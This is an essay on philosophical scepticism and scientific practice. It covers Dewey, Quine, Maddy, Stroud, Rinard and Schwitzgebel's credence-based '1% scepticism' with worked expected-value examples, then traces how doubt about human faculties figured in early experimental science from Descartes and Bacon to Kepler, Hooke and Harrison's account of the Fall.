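John Dewey, the third of the leading early pragmatists, criticized the picture of knowledge that makes the sceptic's question look natural, which he called the spectator theory of knowledge in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929). On this theory, knowing is like looking. The object is already complete, and the mind gazes at it without changing anything. A spectator has only his view, so he can always wonder whether anything lies behind it. Dewey argued that experimental science had made this picture obsolete, because experimenters learn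 about things by doing something to them and seeing what happens. Even an astronomer, who cannot move a star, can change the conditions in which she observes it by passing its light through a prism.

Dewey's account describes laboratory work much better than Descartes's man by the fire does. The chemist found the fault in her thermometer by moving it from ice to boiling water. But in a matched deception she would seem to do the same and get the same readings. Dewey's argument therefore supports only the more modest conclusion that someone who can reliably bring about the results she plans has learned how her surroundings respond, whatever they are made of. This is close to what Chalmers says about simulations.

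### Quine and Maddy on doubts within science

W. V. Quine, who took much from the pragmatists, claimed in "The Nature of Natural Knowledge" (1975) that sceptical doubts are themselves scientific doubts. We call the bent look of a stick in water an illusion only because we believe the stick is straight. Likewise, the brain in a vat is plausible because of what surgeons have learned about the cortex. Quine concluded that anyone who replies to the sceptic may use science too. He accepted that the sceptic may fairly assume science in order to show that it undermines itself.

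Quine then described science in a way that seemed to help the sceptic. He said that people *posit* physical bodies on the basis of sensory data that fall far short of establishing that those bodies exist. The philosopher Barry Stroud, whom Maddy quotes at length, objected that people could then project countless other theories from the same data. The reason we keep our theory must therefore lie in us and not in the world, as sceptics had already argued.

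Maddy avoids this problem by dropping the talk of data and positing. Scientists who study vision describe light reflecting from an object, its effect on the retina, and the processing that usually ends in a correct belief. They do not find a stage at which the perceiver infers a table from meagre evidence. Maddy imagines an inquirer who starts from common sense, trusts her perception subject to correction, and improves her methods as she goes. If you ask this inquirer whether she knows that she has hands, she explains how eyes and brains work and what can interfere with them. She then checks the lighting and makes sure that no unusual substance is in her blood, and if all is well, she answers that she does know.

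Weatherson (2019), in *Review of “What do Philosophers Do”*, describes this procedure as testing everything, but piecemeal, so that the inquirer always takes some beliefs for granted while she checks others. She agrees with Descartes that she believed many falsehoods as a child, but her ordinary methods exposed them, so she sees no reason to suspend those methods. Descartes had a motive that she lacks, because he wanted to replace Aristotle's physics, which had common sense on its side. He told his friend Mersenne privately that the *Meditations* contained the foundations of his own physics. She is willing to read on in case his method produces something more certain than what she has, but his later arguments do not convince her.

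Maddy's inquirer also admits she cannot refute the demon hypothesis. Weatherson complains that this leaves it unclear whether she knows there is no demon but can't prove it to a sceptic, or doesn't know it and rejects closure. Rejecting closure would be awkward for someone who relies on logic and mathematics to extend her results.

### Stroud's chemist

Stroud saw wisdom in relying on common sense and science, but denied that doing so answers the sceptic. In *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism* (1984), he imagined a witness who testifies that he spent the day with the defendant. It would be outrageous for the prosecutor to ask how the witness knows that he didn't dream the whole thing. Nor do we expect a chemist who reports an experiment to explain how she made sure that she wasn't dreaming. Such cases can make it seem that nobody has to rule out dreaming to know something.

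Stroud replies that this does not follow. The question may be outrageous only because it breaks the rules about when to challenge what people say. When a bus is filling up, it is sensible to sit down without working out which seat is best, but that doesn't make your seat the best one. Similarly, the chemist has limited time and shares many assumptions with her readers, so it is reasonable for her to *say* that she knows, even if she doesn't. A philosopher who has no deadline, and wants only to find out whether the chemist knows, has no excuse for leaving a possibility unexamined.

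An example of Maddy's shows the appeal of this. A shopkeeper's assistant bites each coin to test whether it is pure metal, and says he knows that it is. The shopkeeper has an optical device that detects fakes that pass the bite test, but he doesn't mention it, because the people who could make them are in jail. A chemist knows of impurities that the device would miss, and a physicist knows of variations that the chemist would miss. Each of them can see that the previous person's claim was reasonable but not quite right. Stroud's sceptic asks what knowledge is left if we make no allowances at all.

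Explaining how well her senses and methods work doesn't help the chemist. Stroud compares her to a man who says he knows things because he has clear and distinct ideas of them, and God makes all such ideas true. He says he knows this about God by a clear and distinct idea too. She thinks he is wrong, but she too defends her methods with results she got by using them. Each can say only that *if* their theory is true, they know what they claim to know.

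Maddy points out that at every stage of the coin example, somebody knows of a particular kind of fake, or at least expects that future scientists may discover one. No stage requires anyone to rule out an evil demon, so the scale does not support Stroud's conclusion. She also thinks it absurd to demand that people explain something without using their best methods. Stroud himself came to suspect that the demand might rest on an illusion.

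In *Epistemology Without Concepts*, a review of Maddy's 2017 book *What Do Philosophers Do?*, Echeverri picks out another of her objections, that the dream argument gets its force from switching between two kinds of dream. It is plausible that the chemist must be able to rule out an ordinary dream, and she can. She can't rule out an extraordinary dream that includes all her apparent waking and all her tests, but it is much less plausible that she must. This shifts the burden back to the sceptic, who can't rely on closure alone here and needs a separate reason to think that knowledge requires ruling out the extraordinary dream.

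Michael Hannon, in *Skepticism: Impractical, Therefore Implausible*, asks why we would have a concept of knowledge that demands so much. Following the philosopher Edward Craig, he thinks we call people knowers mainly to identify them as reliable sources. A skilled birdwatcher can tell a goldfinch from a woodpecker and a student can't, though neither can tell whether he was put in a vat last night. Anyone who wants to identify the bird should ask the birdwatcher, but a standard that both men fail would not distinguish him from the student. This is a good reason to think Stroud has set the standard for knowledge too high, although he could reply that a word can be useful even when people apply it loosely. However, Hannon's main target is scepticism about knowledge, and the chemist is threatened more by the strong sceptic, who says that her measurements give her no reason to believe anything.

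### Keeping beliefs for practical reasons

Rinard grants the strong sceptic that argument. She imagines a Pragmatic Skeptic who accepts that we have no good evidence for our ordinary beliefs but keeps them anyway, holding that only practical reasons bear on what we should believe and that we are better off with our beliefs than without them. It would be miserable to be truly unsure whether your friends exist, and someone who is unsure whether other people suffer has less reason to help them. The sceptic has shown only that we lack evidence, so to give us a reason to suspend judgement he would still have to show that we would be better off doing so.

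The Pragmatic Skeptic can keep doing science. She believes that scientific methods are more reliable than others, so she consults science when she wants the truth. She can also agree that some of her beliefs, if she had evidence for them, would support others. If she were a chemist, she would still correct her thermometer after the ice bath and publish the same boiling point.

Hannon quotes Duncan Pritchard's 2005 objection to Crispin Wright's view that we are entitled to reject sceptical scenarios without evidence. Pritchard complained that such a view gives us a practical reason to proceed *as if* our beliefs were true, but no reason to think that they *are* true. We already knew that it was practical not to be a sceptic. This is a serious problem for Wright, who meant to answer the sceptic. It's less damaging to Rinard, because she concedes from the start that we have no reason to think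 our beliefs are true and denies that we need one.

Scientists may still feel that they need a justification. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, complained that if nothing justifies reasoning from past cases to new ones, science is no more than a game. Rinard's Pragmatic Skeptic believes that experiments are more reliable than tarot cards, but a tarot reader could believe the reverse, be happier for it, and give the same defense. Rinard accepts much of this. She expects the Pragmatic Skeptic to see her opponents' beliefs as no worse supported than her own, and thinks this might make the skeptic a kinder critic. A journal editor could not work on that basis, because she has to reject papers whose data do not support their conclusions. Rinard can reply that the editor can still talk about evidence in the ordinary way at work.

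Rinard herself raises a harder case for science. A teacher had excellent evaluations last term and has poor ones now. He grants that the evidence no longer supports his belief that he is an excellent teacher, but he keeps the belief. He reasons that, since he is excellent, trying to improve would waste his time. A researcher who still believes in his drug after a second trial has gone against it is in a similar position. Rinard has to say that, given what the teacher believes, he should keep believing it. She adds that the rest of us should press him on why he trusts one set of evaluations and not the other, because people usually find it hard to live with such tensions. If they don't bother him, we may have no reason to point them out.

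The second trial counts against the drug even if the researcher feels no tension, and his colleagues need to be able to say that he should change his mind. James's restriction works better here, because practical reasons might justify trusting perception in general, where no further evidence could help, while evidence decides between particular theories. Rinard's official view doesn't allow this division, because it recognises only practical reasons for belief. But she notes that some of her arguments need only the weaker claim that there are *some* practical reasons for belief, which a scientist could accept.

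A scientist who accepts this limited bargain can still aim at the truth and use the methods she believes will reach it, but she gives up hope of proving to a strong sceptic that they do. She can still argue with the tarot reader, because he is not a strong sceptic. He trusts his eyes and reads the same thermometers, so they can write down what he predicts from the cards and count how often it happens.

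## Whether a small chance of deception should change what a scientist does

A chemist who assigns a credence of 0.01 to a matched deception makes the same forecasts as a colleague who assigns it zero. But what she should do depends on the stakes as well as her expectations. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect to have. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel similarly argues that we should be about 99 per cent confident that the world is roughly as we take it to be, and let the remaining one per cent of doubt influence some of our choices.

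In *Credence-First Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) deliberately says nothing about whether we *know* that we are awake. He complains that philosophers usually pick a sceptical scenario nobody finds likely and then argue about the nature of knowledge, and he would rather ask how likely it is that you are in such a scenario. Clayton Littlejohn replied with an example about Agnes, one of 100 prisoners in a yard where 99 attacked a guard. You can be 99 per cent confident that Agnes took part and still lack the kind of evidence you want. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, likewise denies that a sceptical scenario is worrying only if it deserves significant credence. Littlejohn and Pittard may both be right about what makes scepticism disturbing, but a chemist who has to choose what to do needs credences and stakes.

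### Where the one per cent comes from

Schwitzgebel gives a credence of about 0.1 per cent to each of three possibilities: that he is dreaming, that he is in a small or unstable simulation, and that he is catastrophically wrong about his place in the cosmos. He also gives a little to scenarios he has overlooked. He would accept any total from 0.1 to 1 per cent, give or take a factor of ten.

Schwitzgebel works out the dream figure most fully. He believes that dreams are sketchy, more like daydreams than like seeing, but some prominent researchers think they can be just like waking life. So he gives a 20 per cent credence to being wrong about dreams in general and, if he is wrong, a 20 per cent credence to often dreaming about ordinary working days, which makes 4 per cent overall. In an earlier draft of *1% Skepticism*, he then multiplies this by 5 per cent, because even if he often had such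 dreams, he would usually be awake when he had experiences of this kind. He halves the result for doubts about how to set credences in such cases, and halves it again "just to be skeptical about skepticism". That leaves 0.05 per cent, which he treats as roughly 0.1 per cent.

Chalmers argues that most ordinary beliefs might well be true in a large and stable simulation, so only small or unstable ones count towards the chance of deception. Examples are a simulation that began ten minutes ago or one that contains a single room. Schwitzgebel starts from Bostrom's simulation argument and discounts it heavily for possible objections. Wolfgang Schwarz, for example, objects that the argument predicts simulated people in the future, and we know that we are not in the future. The cosmic errors include being a brain that formed by chance out of disorganised matter, or a creator's brief trial run.

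Schwitzgebel sees no reason to assign even a 0.0001 per cent probability to the idea that aliens put his brain in a vat last night. He considers this scenario, a popular example among philosophers, at least a thousand times less likely than his having an ordinary dream.

### Grounded and ungrounded doubt

Schwitzgebel calls a doubt grounded if our ordinary background beliefs give some positive reason for it, and ungrounded if its only support is that we couldn't tell if we were being deceived. Doubt about whether we are dreaming is grounded, since everybody sleeps and some respectable theories imply that a dream can feel like ordinary waking life. Nothing we believe about the world suggests that anyone is putting brains in vats, so doubt about whether we are brains in vats is ungrounded.

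A doubt can be grounded in a theory that the doubter thinks is probably false. In *Grounds for a Sliver of Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2018) says he rejects the theory of realistic dreams but can't rule it out. A reader suggested that the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, makes hidden aliens with vats more likely. Schwitzgebel agreed that this doubt would be grounded if the paradox supported a theory on which vats were likely, but he couldn't see how it did.

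Grounded doubt meets Peirce's demand for a positive reason, but because that reason comes partly from science, further research could remove it. *Dream deception, cognitive corruption, and insight in dreams* describes experiments in which people who know they are dreaming signal this to researchers with eye movements. If work of this kind showed that dreams are always sketchy, Schwitzgebel would have to lower his figure.

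An obvious objection is that if Schwitzgebel is dreaming, he may also have dreamed the research on dreams. In *The Weirdness of the World*, he answers with the example of a prisoner who sees the outside world only through video monitors. One day the monitors show people laughing about having faked the footage. That footage might be fake too, but the prisoner would be foolish to go back to trusting the monitors completely. This answer seems right for small credences, but Schwitzgebel concedes that a credence above 50 per cent in one particular scenario would probably undermine itself.

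### What Schwitzgebel did about it

One winter break, on an empty path across his campus, Schwitzgebel spread his arms and leapt in case he was dreaming and could fly, but he stayed on the ground. He had been reading about false awakenings, and put the chance that he was dreaming at about 0.3 per cent. He valued flying at 100, a failed leap while awake at −0.1, a failed leap in a dream at −1.05, and walking to the library in a dream at −1. If he had an even chance of flying in a dream, leaping had an expected value of about +0.05, and walking on had one of about −0.003.

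The answer depends heavily on the 0.3. With the same values, leaping is better only if his credence is above about 0.2 per cent, so at his usual 0.1 per cent he should have kept walking.

On another day, he was evenly split between weeding his garden and reading Borges. Weeding was unpleasant but had more long-term value, and he supposed that half of the sceptical scenarios would wipe out any long-term value. With one per cent credence in the sceptical scenarios, the expected value was 2.995 for reading and 2.980 for weeding, so he read.

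Sometimes the doubt didn't change what he did. During a rough descent into New York, he estimated that he had a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a crash, and a much higher chance of dying that day because someone switched off a simulation he was living in. He could do nothing about either risk, so he took no action. He also noticed that he wasn't frightened.

Schwitzgebel stopped calling himself an atheist because several of his sceptical scenarios include something like a god. He worries that a 99.8 per cent credence in other people's existence might justify caring about them very slightly less. He conjectures that reading good sceptics makes people less dogmatic, which psychologists could test. If he is right, radical doubt might improve a scientist's temperament without supporting any particular change in her methods.

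### When a small credence changes a choice

Suppose a chemist must choose between A and B. Let p be her credence that she is deceived. A is worth a if the world is real and a′ if she is deceived, and B is worth b or b′. The expected value of A minus that of B is:

(1 − p)(a − b) + p(a′ − b′)

If both options are worth the same amount under deception, even if that amount is zero, the better option in the real world is better overall, however large p is, as long as it is below 1. The doubt can reverse her choice only if the option that is worse in the real world is better under deception, and by enough to make up for how unlikely deception is.

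| Option | Value if the world is real | Value if deceived | Expected value, p = 1% | Expected value, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 99 | 99.9 |
| B | 99.5 | 60 | 99.105 | 99.4605 |

If the chance of deception is one per cent, B is the better choice, even though A is better if the world is real. A becomes the better choice once the chance falls below about 0.83 per cent, so a scientist who puts it at 0.1 per cent should choose A.

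Even a tiny chance of deception could change what a scientist should do if the stakes were large enough. For example, a vat operator might grant endless bliss to chemists who skip their control experiments. Schwitzgebel's best reply is that it's just as easy to imagine an operator who rewards chemists for running them, so such possibilities roughly cancel out. He also thinks it's reasonable to ignore anything with a probability below about one in 10³⁰.

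### Choices in a laboratory

A chemist could check that she is awake before each experiment, but the tests Schwitzgebel uses aren't dependable. He pinches himself, looks at some text, which he thinks is rarely stable in a dream, and flicks a light switch, which he thinks doesn't change the light in a dream. Some people report reading stable text in dreams, and Schwitzgebel told the physicist Sean Carroll that dreamers sometimes ask themselves whether they are dreaming and decide that they aren't.

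Suppose a chemist can test whether she is dreaming by flicking a switch, and the test detects half of all dreams and never gives a false alarm. If she passes, her credence that she is dreaming falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. This makes no difference to her chemistry, because a dreamed experiment uses up no real ethanol and leaves her with no results to record or publish when she wakes. If she fails, she might be able to enjoy flying in the dream, which is a fair personal reason to take the test but not a scientific one.

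A chemist who dozes off at the bench during a night shift may be unsure whether she added the catalyst or only dreamed that she did. This local doubt gives her a better reason to run a check than radical doubt does, and she can settle it by weighing the bottle.

Schwitzgebel's reasoning about Borges gives scientists little reason to choose quick results over long projects. On his assumptions, a one per cent credence in deception takes half a per cent off the value of anything in the distant future. A ten-year project worth 100 drops to 99.5, so a one-month project that pays off immediately would overtake it only if it was already worth more than 99.5. With a credence of 0.1 per cent, the threshold would be 99.95. Nobody can value research that finely, and a one-in-twenty chance of losing the funding would matter ten times as much as the larger of these discounts.

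Even this exaggerates the advantage of quick results. Most of a paper's value comes from what other people later do with it, so if the world ends tonight, a paper finished this month is nearly as worthless as a ten-year project. The doubt is a reason to prefer things she can enjoy now, such as an afternoon reading Borges, to both.

A small chance of deception limits how confident a scientist can be in her result. If she has a 0.1 per cent credence in deception scenarios where the result would be false, she can't be more than 99.9 per cent confident in it, however much data she collects. But she need not change what she publishes. When particle physicists announce a discovery, they typically report that chance alone would produce such a strong signal less than about once in 3.5 million tries. They calculate that figure on the assumption that they and the detector are real, and it doesn't measure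 how confident they are that the particle exists.

Adding a warning about dreams to every paper wouldn't help either. It would lower confidence in every result by the same amount, so it would give readers no reason to trust one paper over another. A reader who is awake, with the paper in front of him, already knows that its author didn't dream it. Unnoticed mistakes in the apparatus or the analysis are a far better reason for caution, and for most experiments the chance of such a mistake is probably much higher than one in a thousand.

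Carroll discussed someone who puts the chance of a particle collider destroying the world below one in ten billion. A physicist with a 0.1 per cent credence in radical error can't be that sure of anything in physics. But this is no reason to leave the machine off, unless she thinks that, if she is deceived, switching it on is more dangerous than leaving it off. The possibility that she is dreaming or living in a small simulation gives her no reason to think so, but the possibility of a mistake in the safety calculation does, because it could hide a real danger in switching the machine on.

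### Lower figures, or none

The philosopher John Greco, whom Schwitzgebel quotes as an opponent, says there is no practical problem about scepticism. He says people who can't find the flaw in a sceptical argument are not paralysed or filled with dread, and "life goes on just the same". Greco is mostly right about how people react, and Schwitzgebel's calm on the plane supports him. But this doesn't show that ignoring the doubt is always rational, and the leap on the path is a small counterexample if Schwitzgebel's numbers are right. For laboratory work, Greco is also very nearly right about what is rational.

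Other opponents think one per cent is far too high. Carroll asked why the figure shouldn't be one in ten billion. Schwitzgebel admitted he had no rigorous argument, but said that once you give a few per cent probability to the idea that you often have experiences like these in your sleep, it's hard to see what could lower the figure that far.

A chemist could perhaps partly justify a low estimate of the chance that she is dreaming. Suppose she has spent 5,000 days at the bench and has never woken to find that one of them was a dream. If she could trust that record, a simple estimate would put the chance that today is a dream at about one in 5,000, or 0.02 per cent. But the record may be unreliable, because people forget most of their dreams and she may be dreaming that she has such a record.

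The figure for simulations is much less reliable. If an unstable simulation had an even chance of breaking down each day, ten uneventful days would make it about a thousand times less likely that the scientist is in one. But a simulation that started this morning could have given her false memories of those days. Huemer's point that very few simulators would want to produce a life like ours also counts against small simulations, but it doesn't apply to dreams, which need no designer.

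A neuroscientist who commented on *Grounds for a Sliver of Skepticism* made the more basic objection that no behavioural test could show whether such numbers are accurate. Schwitzgebel replied that he uses percentages only as a rough measure of confidence. In *The Weirdness of the World*, he adds that someone who doesn't know how certain to be shouldn't respond by becoming completely certain. Huemer argues that we can't get all our probabilities from observation, because we must first judge how strongly the observations support them. He also notes that our ordinary beliefs aren't necessarily improbable just because we can't tell how probable they are.

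These replies justify keeping some doubt, but a chemist needs a specific probability to calculate whether A or B is the better choice. Schwitzgebel's range, at its widest, runs from 0.01 to 10 per cent, and the better choice switches at 0.83 per cent. A chemist who accepted the whole range could not calculate which to choose. She could ignore the doubt and pick A. If the world is real, she would lose at most half a per cent by picking B.

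## How doubt about human faculties entered early experimental science

A chemist today loses almost nothing by ignoring Descartes's demon. But many of her methods go back to people who lived around his time, and several of them wrote at length about how badly humans see, remember and reason. If that worry led them to take up instruments and experiments, then doubt about our faculties has already made a large difference to science.

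If a seventeenth-century author wrote about the weakness of the senses and also used a microscope, that doesn't show that the doubt led him to use it. He may have had other reasons, or he may have found the doubt convenient for defending something he was already doing. It also matters whether his doubt was global or local, because nobody denies that local doubts improve experiments.

### Descartes and the colour of things

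Descartes meant to doubt everything only once, and his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) opens by telling the seeker after truth to do so once in his lifetime. As Maddy recounts, he asked Mersenne not to tell people how the *Meditations* would support his physics, because he hoped readers would get used to his principles before they noticed that these destroyed Aristotle's.

Aristotle's followers held that physical objects really have the wide variety of qualities we experience in them. Descartes wanted to explain everything about bodies by the size, shape and motion of their particles, later called primary qualities. He held that colour and warmth as we experience them, later called secondary qualities, exist only in us. According to Daniel Garber, whom Maddy quotes, Descartes thought this change required extreme doubt because people form a prejudice about the senses in childhood. Descartes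 believed that small children are so immersed in their bodies that they can't tell sensations from the things that cause them. They grow up convinced that the senses show the world as it is. Aristotle's physics is a systematic version of this prejudice. Adults find it very hard to give up the prejudice, so Descartes asks them to suspend all their beliefs about bodies at once.

Descartes then asks what he still understands about bodies. A piece of wax held near a fire loses its smell, hardness and shape but is still the same wax, so he concludes that he understands it as something that takes up space and can change shape. Later he argues that God exists and is no deceiver, and concludes from this that bodies exist and have the properties that geometry describes. He does not draw the same conclusion about heat. Someone who walks towards a fire feels warmth, then pain as they get closer. Nobody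 thinks the pain is in the fire, and Descartes sees no better reason to think the warmth is.

Descartes used this global doubt to change a scientific theory, but others reached much the same theory without it. In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo wrote that if someone took away all ears, tongues and noses, shapes, numbers and motions would remain, but tastes, smells and sounds would not. He compared these sensations to tickling. Descartes himself had already argued in *The World*, which he was ready to publish in 1633, that our sensation of light need not resemble whatever causes it.

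The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* calls Descartes a mathematician first, a natural philosopher second and a metaphysician third. But he told Mersenne in 1630 that he would never have found the foundations of his physics if he had not first tried to know God and himself. This is good evidence that metaphysics came early in his work, though he did not mention doubt. Radical doubt probably did more to help him persuade people brought up on Aristotle than to help him develop his physics. It is hard to find any effect of it on his experiments. For example, he studied the rainbow by measuring the angles at which colours appeared in a large glass globe full of water, and doubting his senses would not have helped him do this.

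The idea of total deception was also much older than his physics. *The Genealogy of Demonology* (Leitz, 2022) traces the demon argument to medieval theories of divine power and demonic deception, combined with the remains of ancient scepticism. William of Ockham, for example, held that God could destroy a star and still make someone see it. According to Leitz, the thinkers who first combined these ideas did so for methodological purposes, and sceptics adopted the argument later. Imagining total deception was not enough to produce an experimental science, since the idea was present in fourteenth-century Oxford and no such science developed there.

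### Bacon's idols

Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and Lord Chancellor, had a more practical doubt. In *The New Organon* (1620), he described four kinds of "idols", or lasting sources of error. Idols of the tribe affect everybody, those of the cave come from a person's own temperament and education, those of the marketplace come from words, and those of the theatre come from philosophical systems. One idol of the tribe is that people notice cases that fit their beliefs and overlook the rest. To illustrate this, Bacon told of a man in a temple who saw pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and survived shipwrecks. The man asked where the pictures were of those who had made vows and drowned.

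Bacon designed a procedure that makes such mistakes less likely. To investigate heat, he first listed cases where it is present. He then listed similar cases where it is absent. The sun's rays are warm, for example, but the moon's did not seem to be. An investigator who has to fill in this second list can't collect only the examples that suit him. A third list compared cases where heat is present in different degrees.

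A very general doubt about human faculties shaped procedure in early experimental science, though the doubt was not global. Bacon remarked that he and the sceptics started out in nearly the same place, but they concluded that nothing could be known, while he wanted to help the senses and the understanding. He thought we should use the senses only to judge the experiment, and use the experiment to judge nature. A chemist follows this advice when she looks at where the mercury stands and uses the thermometer to measure how hot the flask is. She can't do this if she doubts that she can see the mercury.

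Bacon's influence on experiments is less clear, since few scientists ever filled in his lists. William Harvey, who was Bacon's doctor and discovered the circulation of the blood, reportedly said that Bacon wrote philosophy like a Lord Chancellor. Harvey had learned his method from anatomists who admired Aristotle, and he did not need Bacon's theory of the idols to think of tying ligatures round people's arms to see which way the blood flowed.

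### Living with the sceptics

The historian Richard Popkin gave scepticism a much larger role. In the sixteenth century, scholars rediscovered the arguments of the ancient sceptics just as Christians in the Reformation were disputing how to recognise a true belief. Montaigne made the sceptical arguments fashionable, and Popkin called his essay on them "the womb of modern thought", because later philosophers had either to refute them, as Descartes tried to do, or to find a way to live with them.

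Popkin credited Marin Mersenne and Pierre Gassendi with finding a way to live with sceptical doubts. Mersenne, a friar in Paris who corresponded with scientists all over Europe, published a long reply to the sceptics in 1625. He granted that we don't know the inner natures of things, but insisted that we can learn the laws by which they appear to us, such as those of optics. Gassendi, a priest and astronomer, added that we can infer hidden things from visible signs. For example, people inferred from sweat that the skin has pores long before anyone saw them through a microscope. In his objections to the *Meditations*, Gassendi complained that Descartes had no need to invent a deceiver, because it would have been enough to mention the weakness of human nature.

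Popkin called this position mitigated scepticism, Hume's name for his own milder doubt, and it affected which theories scientists could accept. Aristotle's followers wanted explanations that started from the essences of things. If Mersenne was right, a theory that correctly described how things appear was respectable even if nobody knew what lay behind the appearances. The sceptics' arguments had covered all the senses at once, so global doubt seems to have helped change what people expected of a science.

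It is hard to find a measurement that Mersenne made because he doubted human faculties. His best-known quarrel with an experiment came from ordinary doubt about another person's results. In 1636 he wrote that he doubted whether Galileo had really rolled balls down inclined planes, because Galileo's figures often disagreed with what Mersenne found when he tried the experiment.

### Kepler's sheet of paper

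The German astronomer Johannes Kepler complained more specifically that the eye enlarges the edges of bright things, particularly in the dark. Gal and Chen-Morris (2010), in *Empiricism Without the Senses*, describe how he made this point in his *Optics* of 1604 in response to Tycho Brahe, whose observations were the most accurate of the age. Brahe had found that the moon looked smaller when it crossed the sun than when it was full, and concluded that it was smaller than people had assumed. Kepler wrote that astronomers "must not trust the sense of sight" and should use a camera obscura, a dark room or box in which light from a small hole throws an image on a screen.

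Kepler had to understand the camera's faults too. He put a book on a high shelf to stand for the sun and fixed a board with a many-sided hole below it. He ran a thread from a corner of the book through the hole to the floor, moved it around the edge of the hole, and chalked the outline it made. Each point on the book gave an outline in the shape of the hole, and together the outlines formed an upside-down book with blurred edges.

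The same blurring affects a picture of an eclipse. Suppose the hole is 2 millimetres wide and the paper is 2 metres away. The moon's dark disc should be about 18 millimetres across, but sunlight spills over it by 1 millimetre on every side, so it measures only 16, about a ninth too small. An astronomer who knows the width of the hole can add the 2 millimetres back, just as the chemist corrected her thermometer.

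Gal and Chen-Morris argue that Kepler and Galileo used instruments to replace the eye rather than to help it. Kepler treated the pupil as a window and the retina as a screen, so the eye became one more optical device, with errors of its own. Galileo went further in a dispute over comets and made the telescope the standard for judging the eye. To record sunspots, he projected the sun's image through the telescope onto a sheet of paper and marked the spots with a pen.

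The camera obscura changed the eye's job but did not replace the eye, because somebody still had to look at the paper. People are bad at judging the size of a glaring disc in a dark sky but good at judging where a line falls on a white page. Kepler could use this difference only because he trusted his eyes for the second task. In 1602, when he saw a dark spot in the camera's image of the moon, he moved the paper and found that the spot did not move with it, so it was not a mark on the paper. His doubt applied to every human eye, but it was local because it concerned only the first kind of judgment. Gal and Chen-Morris agree that Kepler was not promoting scepticism about the senses, and quote his hope of subduing "the hostile fortress of doubt".

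Kepler's optics may have strengthened that fortress. He could not explain how a picture on the retina becomes an experience, and he left the problem to the natural philosophers. Gal and Chen-Morris (2010), in *Baroque Optics and the Disappearance of the Observer*, argue that this was the origin of Descartes's doubt. If so, the influence ran from science to scepticism. Descartes did call Kepler his first master in optics, and a blurred, upside-down image on the retina is a good reason to deny that sensations resemble their causes. Leitz's medieval theologians seem the likelier source for the supposition that there is no sky, since the retinal image gives little reason for it.

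### Adam's eyesight

Harrison, in *The Fall of Man and the Foundations of Science*, makes the most ambitious case that doubt about human faculties produced experimental science. Most Christians of the time believed that Adam had known nearly everything about nature and that his sin had damaged the minds and bodies of all his descendants. Harrison argues that the methods people proposed for science depended largely on what they thought Adam had lost. Those who thought he had lost sharp senses believed his descendants needed instruments. Those who thought nature itself had become harder to understand believed they had to interfere with it in experiments to learn how it worked. Those who thought the damage was severe expected science to progress slowly and produce only probable results.

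Joseph Glanvill, an early fellow and outspoken champion of the Royal Society, took literally the idea that the Fall had damaged the human senses. In *The Vanity of Dogmatizing* (1661), he speculated that Adam could see the heavens in detail without "a Galileo's tube" and watch the blood moving under transparent skin. Glanvill named five instruments that made up for some of the loss: the telescope, the microscope, the thermometer, the barometer and the air pump.

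Robert Hooke, who ran the Society's experiments, gave a more sober version in the preface to *Micrographia* (1665), his book of microscopic observations. He blamed human error partly on inborn corruption and partly on upbringing and the company of other people, and thought the "experimental philosophy" was the only remedy. He went through the senses, the memory and the reason in turn, asking what was wrong with each and what might help it. Lenses would help sight, and Hooke hoped for similar inventions for hearing, smell, taste and touch. Written tables of observations would make up for poor memory. He later said that the eye can't make out anything that takes up less than half a minute of arc, which is about a millimetre and a half at ten metres.

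Harrison uses the Fall to correct Popkin. The ancient sceptics thought ignorance was natural and advised people to accept it calmly, whereas someone who believed that Adam once had better knowledge had a reason to try to repair the damage done by the Fall. This is a good point, and it also shows why the doubt was not global. Glanvill and Hooke thought our senses were worse than Adam's but still good enough for grinding a lens and seeing what it revealed. Their beliefs about Genesis also gave them a positive reason for the doubt.

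It is less clear that the doubt changed what they did. Hooke's most careful precaution came from working with the microscope. A fly's eye looked like a lattice full of holes in one light and like a surface covered with golden nails in sunshine, so he examined it in many lights and positions before he drew anything. An observer who had never heard of Adam's fall would have had the same problem.

Belief in the Fall also led people to very different methods. John Sergeant, who defended Aristotle and opposed the Society's experiments, began his book on method by asking what had disabled human reason, and reported the theologians' answer, original sin. Robert South, a famous preacher, thought Adam's knowledge was almost beyond recovery, and said that the fellows of the Royal Society could admire nothing "except fleas, lice, and themselves". Harrison can reply that these men disagreed about which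 faculties the Fall had damaged and how badly. But if the doctrine can be adjusted to suit almost any method, it does little to explain why one person chose experiments and another logic.

Harrison's general pattern has some support. Blaise Pascal, who took a very dark view of the Fall and scolded Descartes for ignoring it, had a barometer carried up a mountain to see whether the mercury would drop. But Harrison admits that the match between religious views and scientific methods is far from perfect, and the Jesuits fit the pattern badly. They trusted the naked eye, yet they compared observations of the 1618 comets from Rome, Cologne and other cities to work out how far away the comets were. The historian Baker also warns against assuming that Aristotle's followers were hostile to experiment.

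The clearest case of a project that came from the Bible is John Wilkins's new language, which failed. Wilkins, a founder of the Royal Society, believed that God had cursed both human labour and human language, and he published his language in 1668 to relieve the second curse. Its words were supposed to show the nature of whatever they named, which required him to classify everything in the world, and he couldn't. His former collaborator George Dalgarno had already published a rival language, but only one person is known to have used it, and he used it to insult Dalgarno. Even Wilkins's project had other motives, since Latin was losing its place as the common language of scholars.

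Harrison's evidence explains how people defended experiments better than it explains why they performed them. Critics complained that experiments could not reveal causes or match the certainty of geometry. Glanvill could answer that fallen humans had no right to expect that much. This defence may have mattered a good deal, because a new scientific society needs members and supporters. Later writers gradually dropped Adam's fall from the argument, but people continued to perform experiments.

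### Craftsmen, lawyers and other theologians

In the 1940s, the historian Edgar Zilsel argued that the experimental method came from skilled craftsmen. One of his examples was Robert Norman, a London compass maker who was trying to explain a fault in his compasses and showed no sign of worrying about the human mind. Norman balanced his needles before he magnetised them, and found to his annoyance that the north end always dipped afterwards. He used to correct this with a little wax, until he spoiled a good needle by cutting it too short. He described his search for the cause in a book of 1581. He weighed pieces of metal before and after magnetising them, in case the magnet had made them heavier, and found no difference. Then he floated a needle under water on a piece of cork, and saw that it tilted without sinking. William Gilbert drew on this work in his book about magnets, which appeared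 twenty years before Bacon published his account of the idols.

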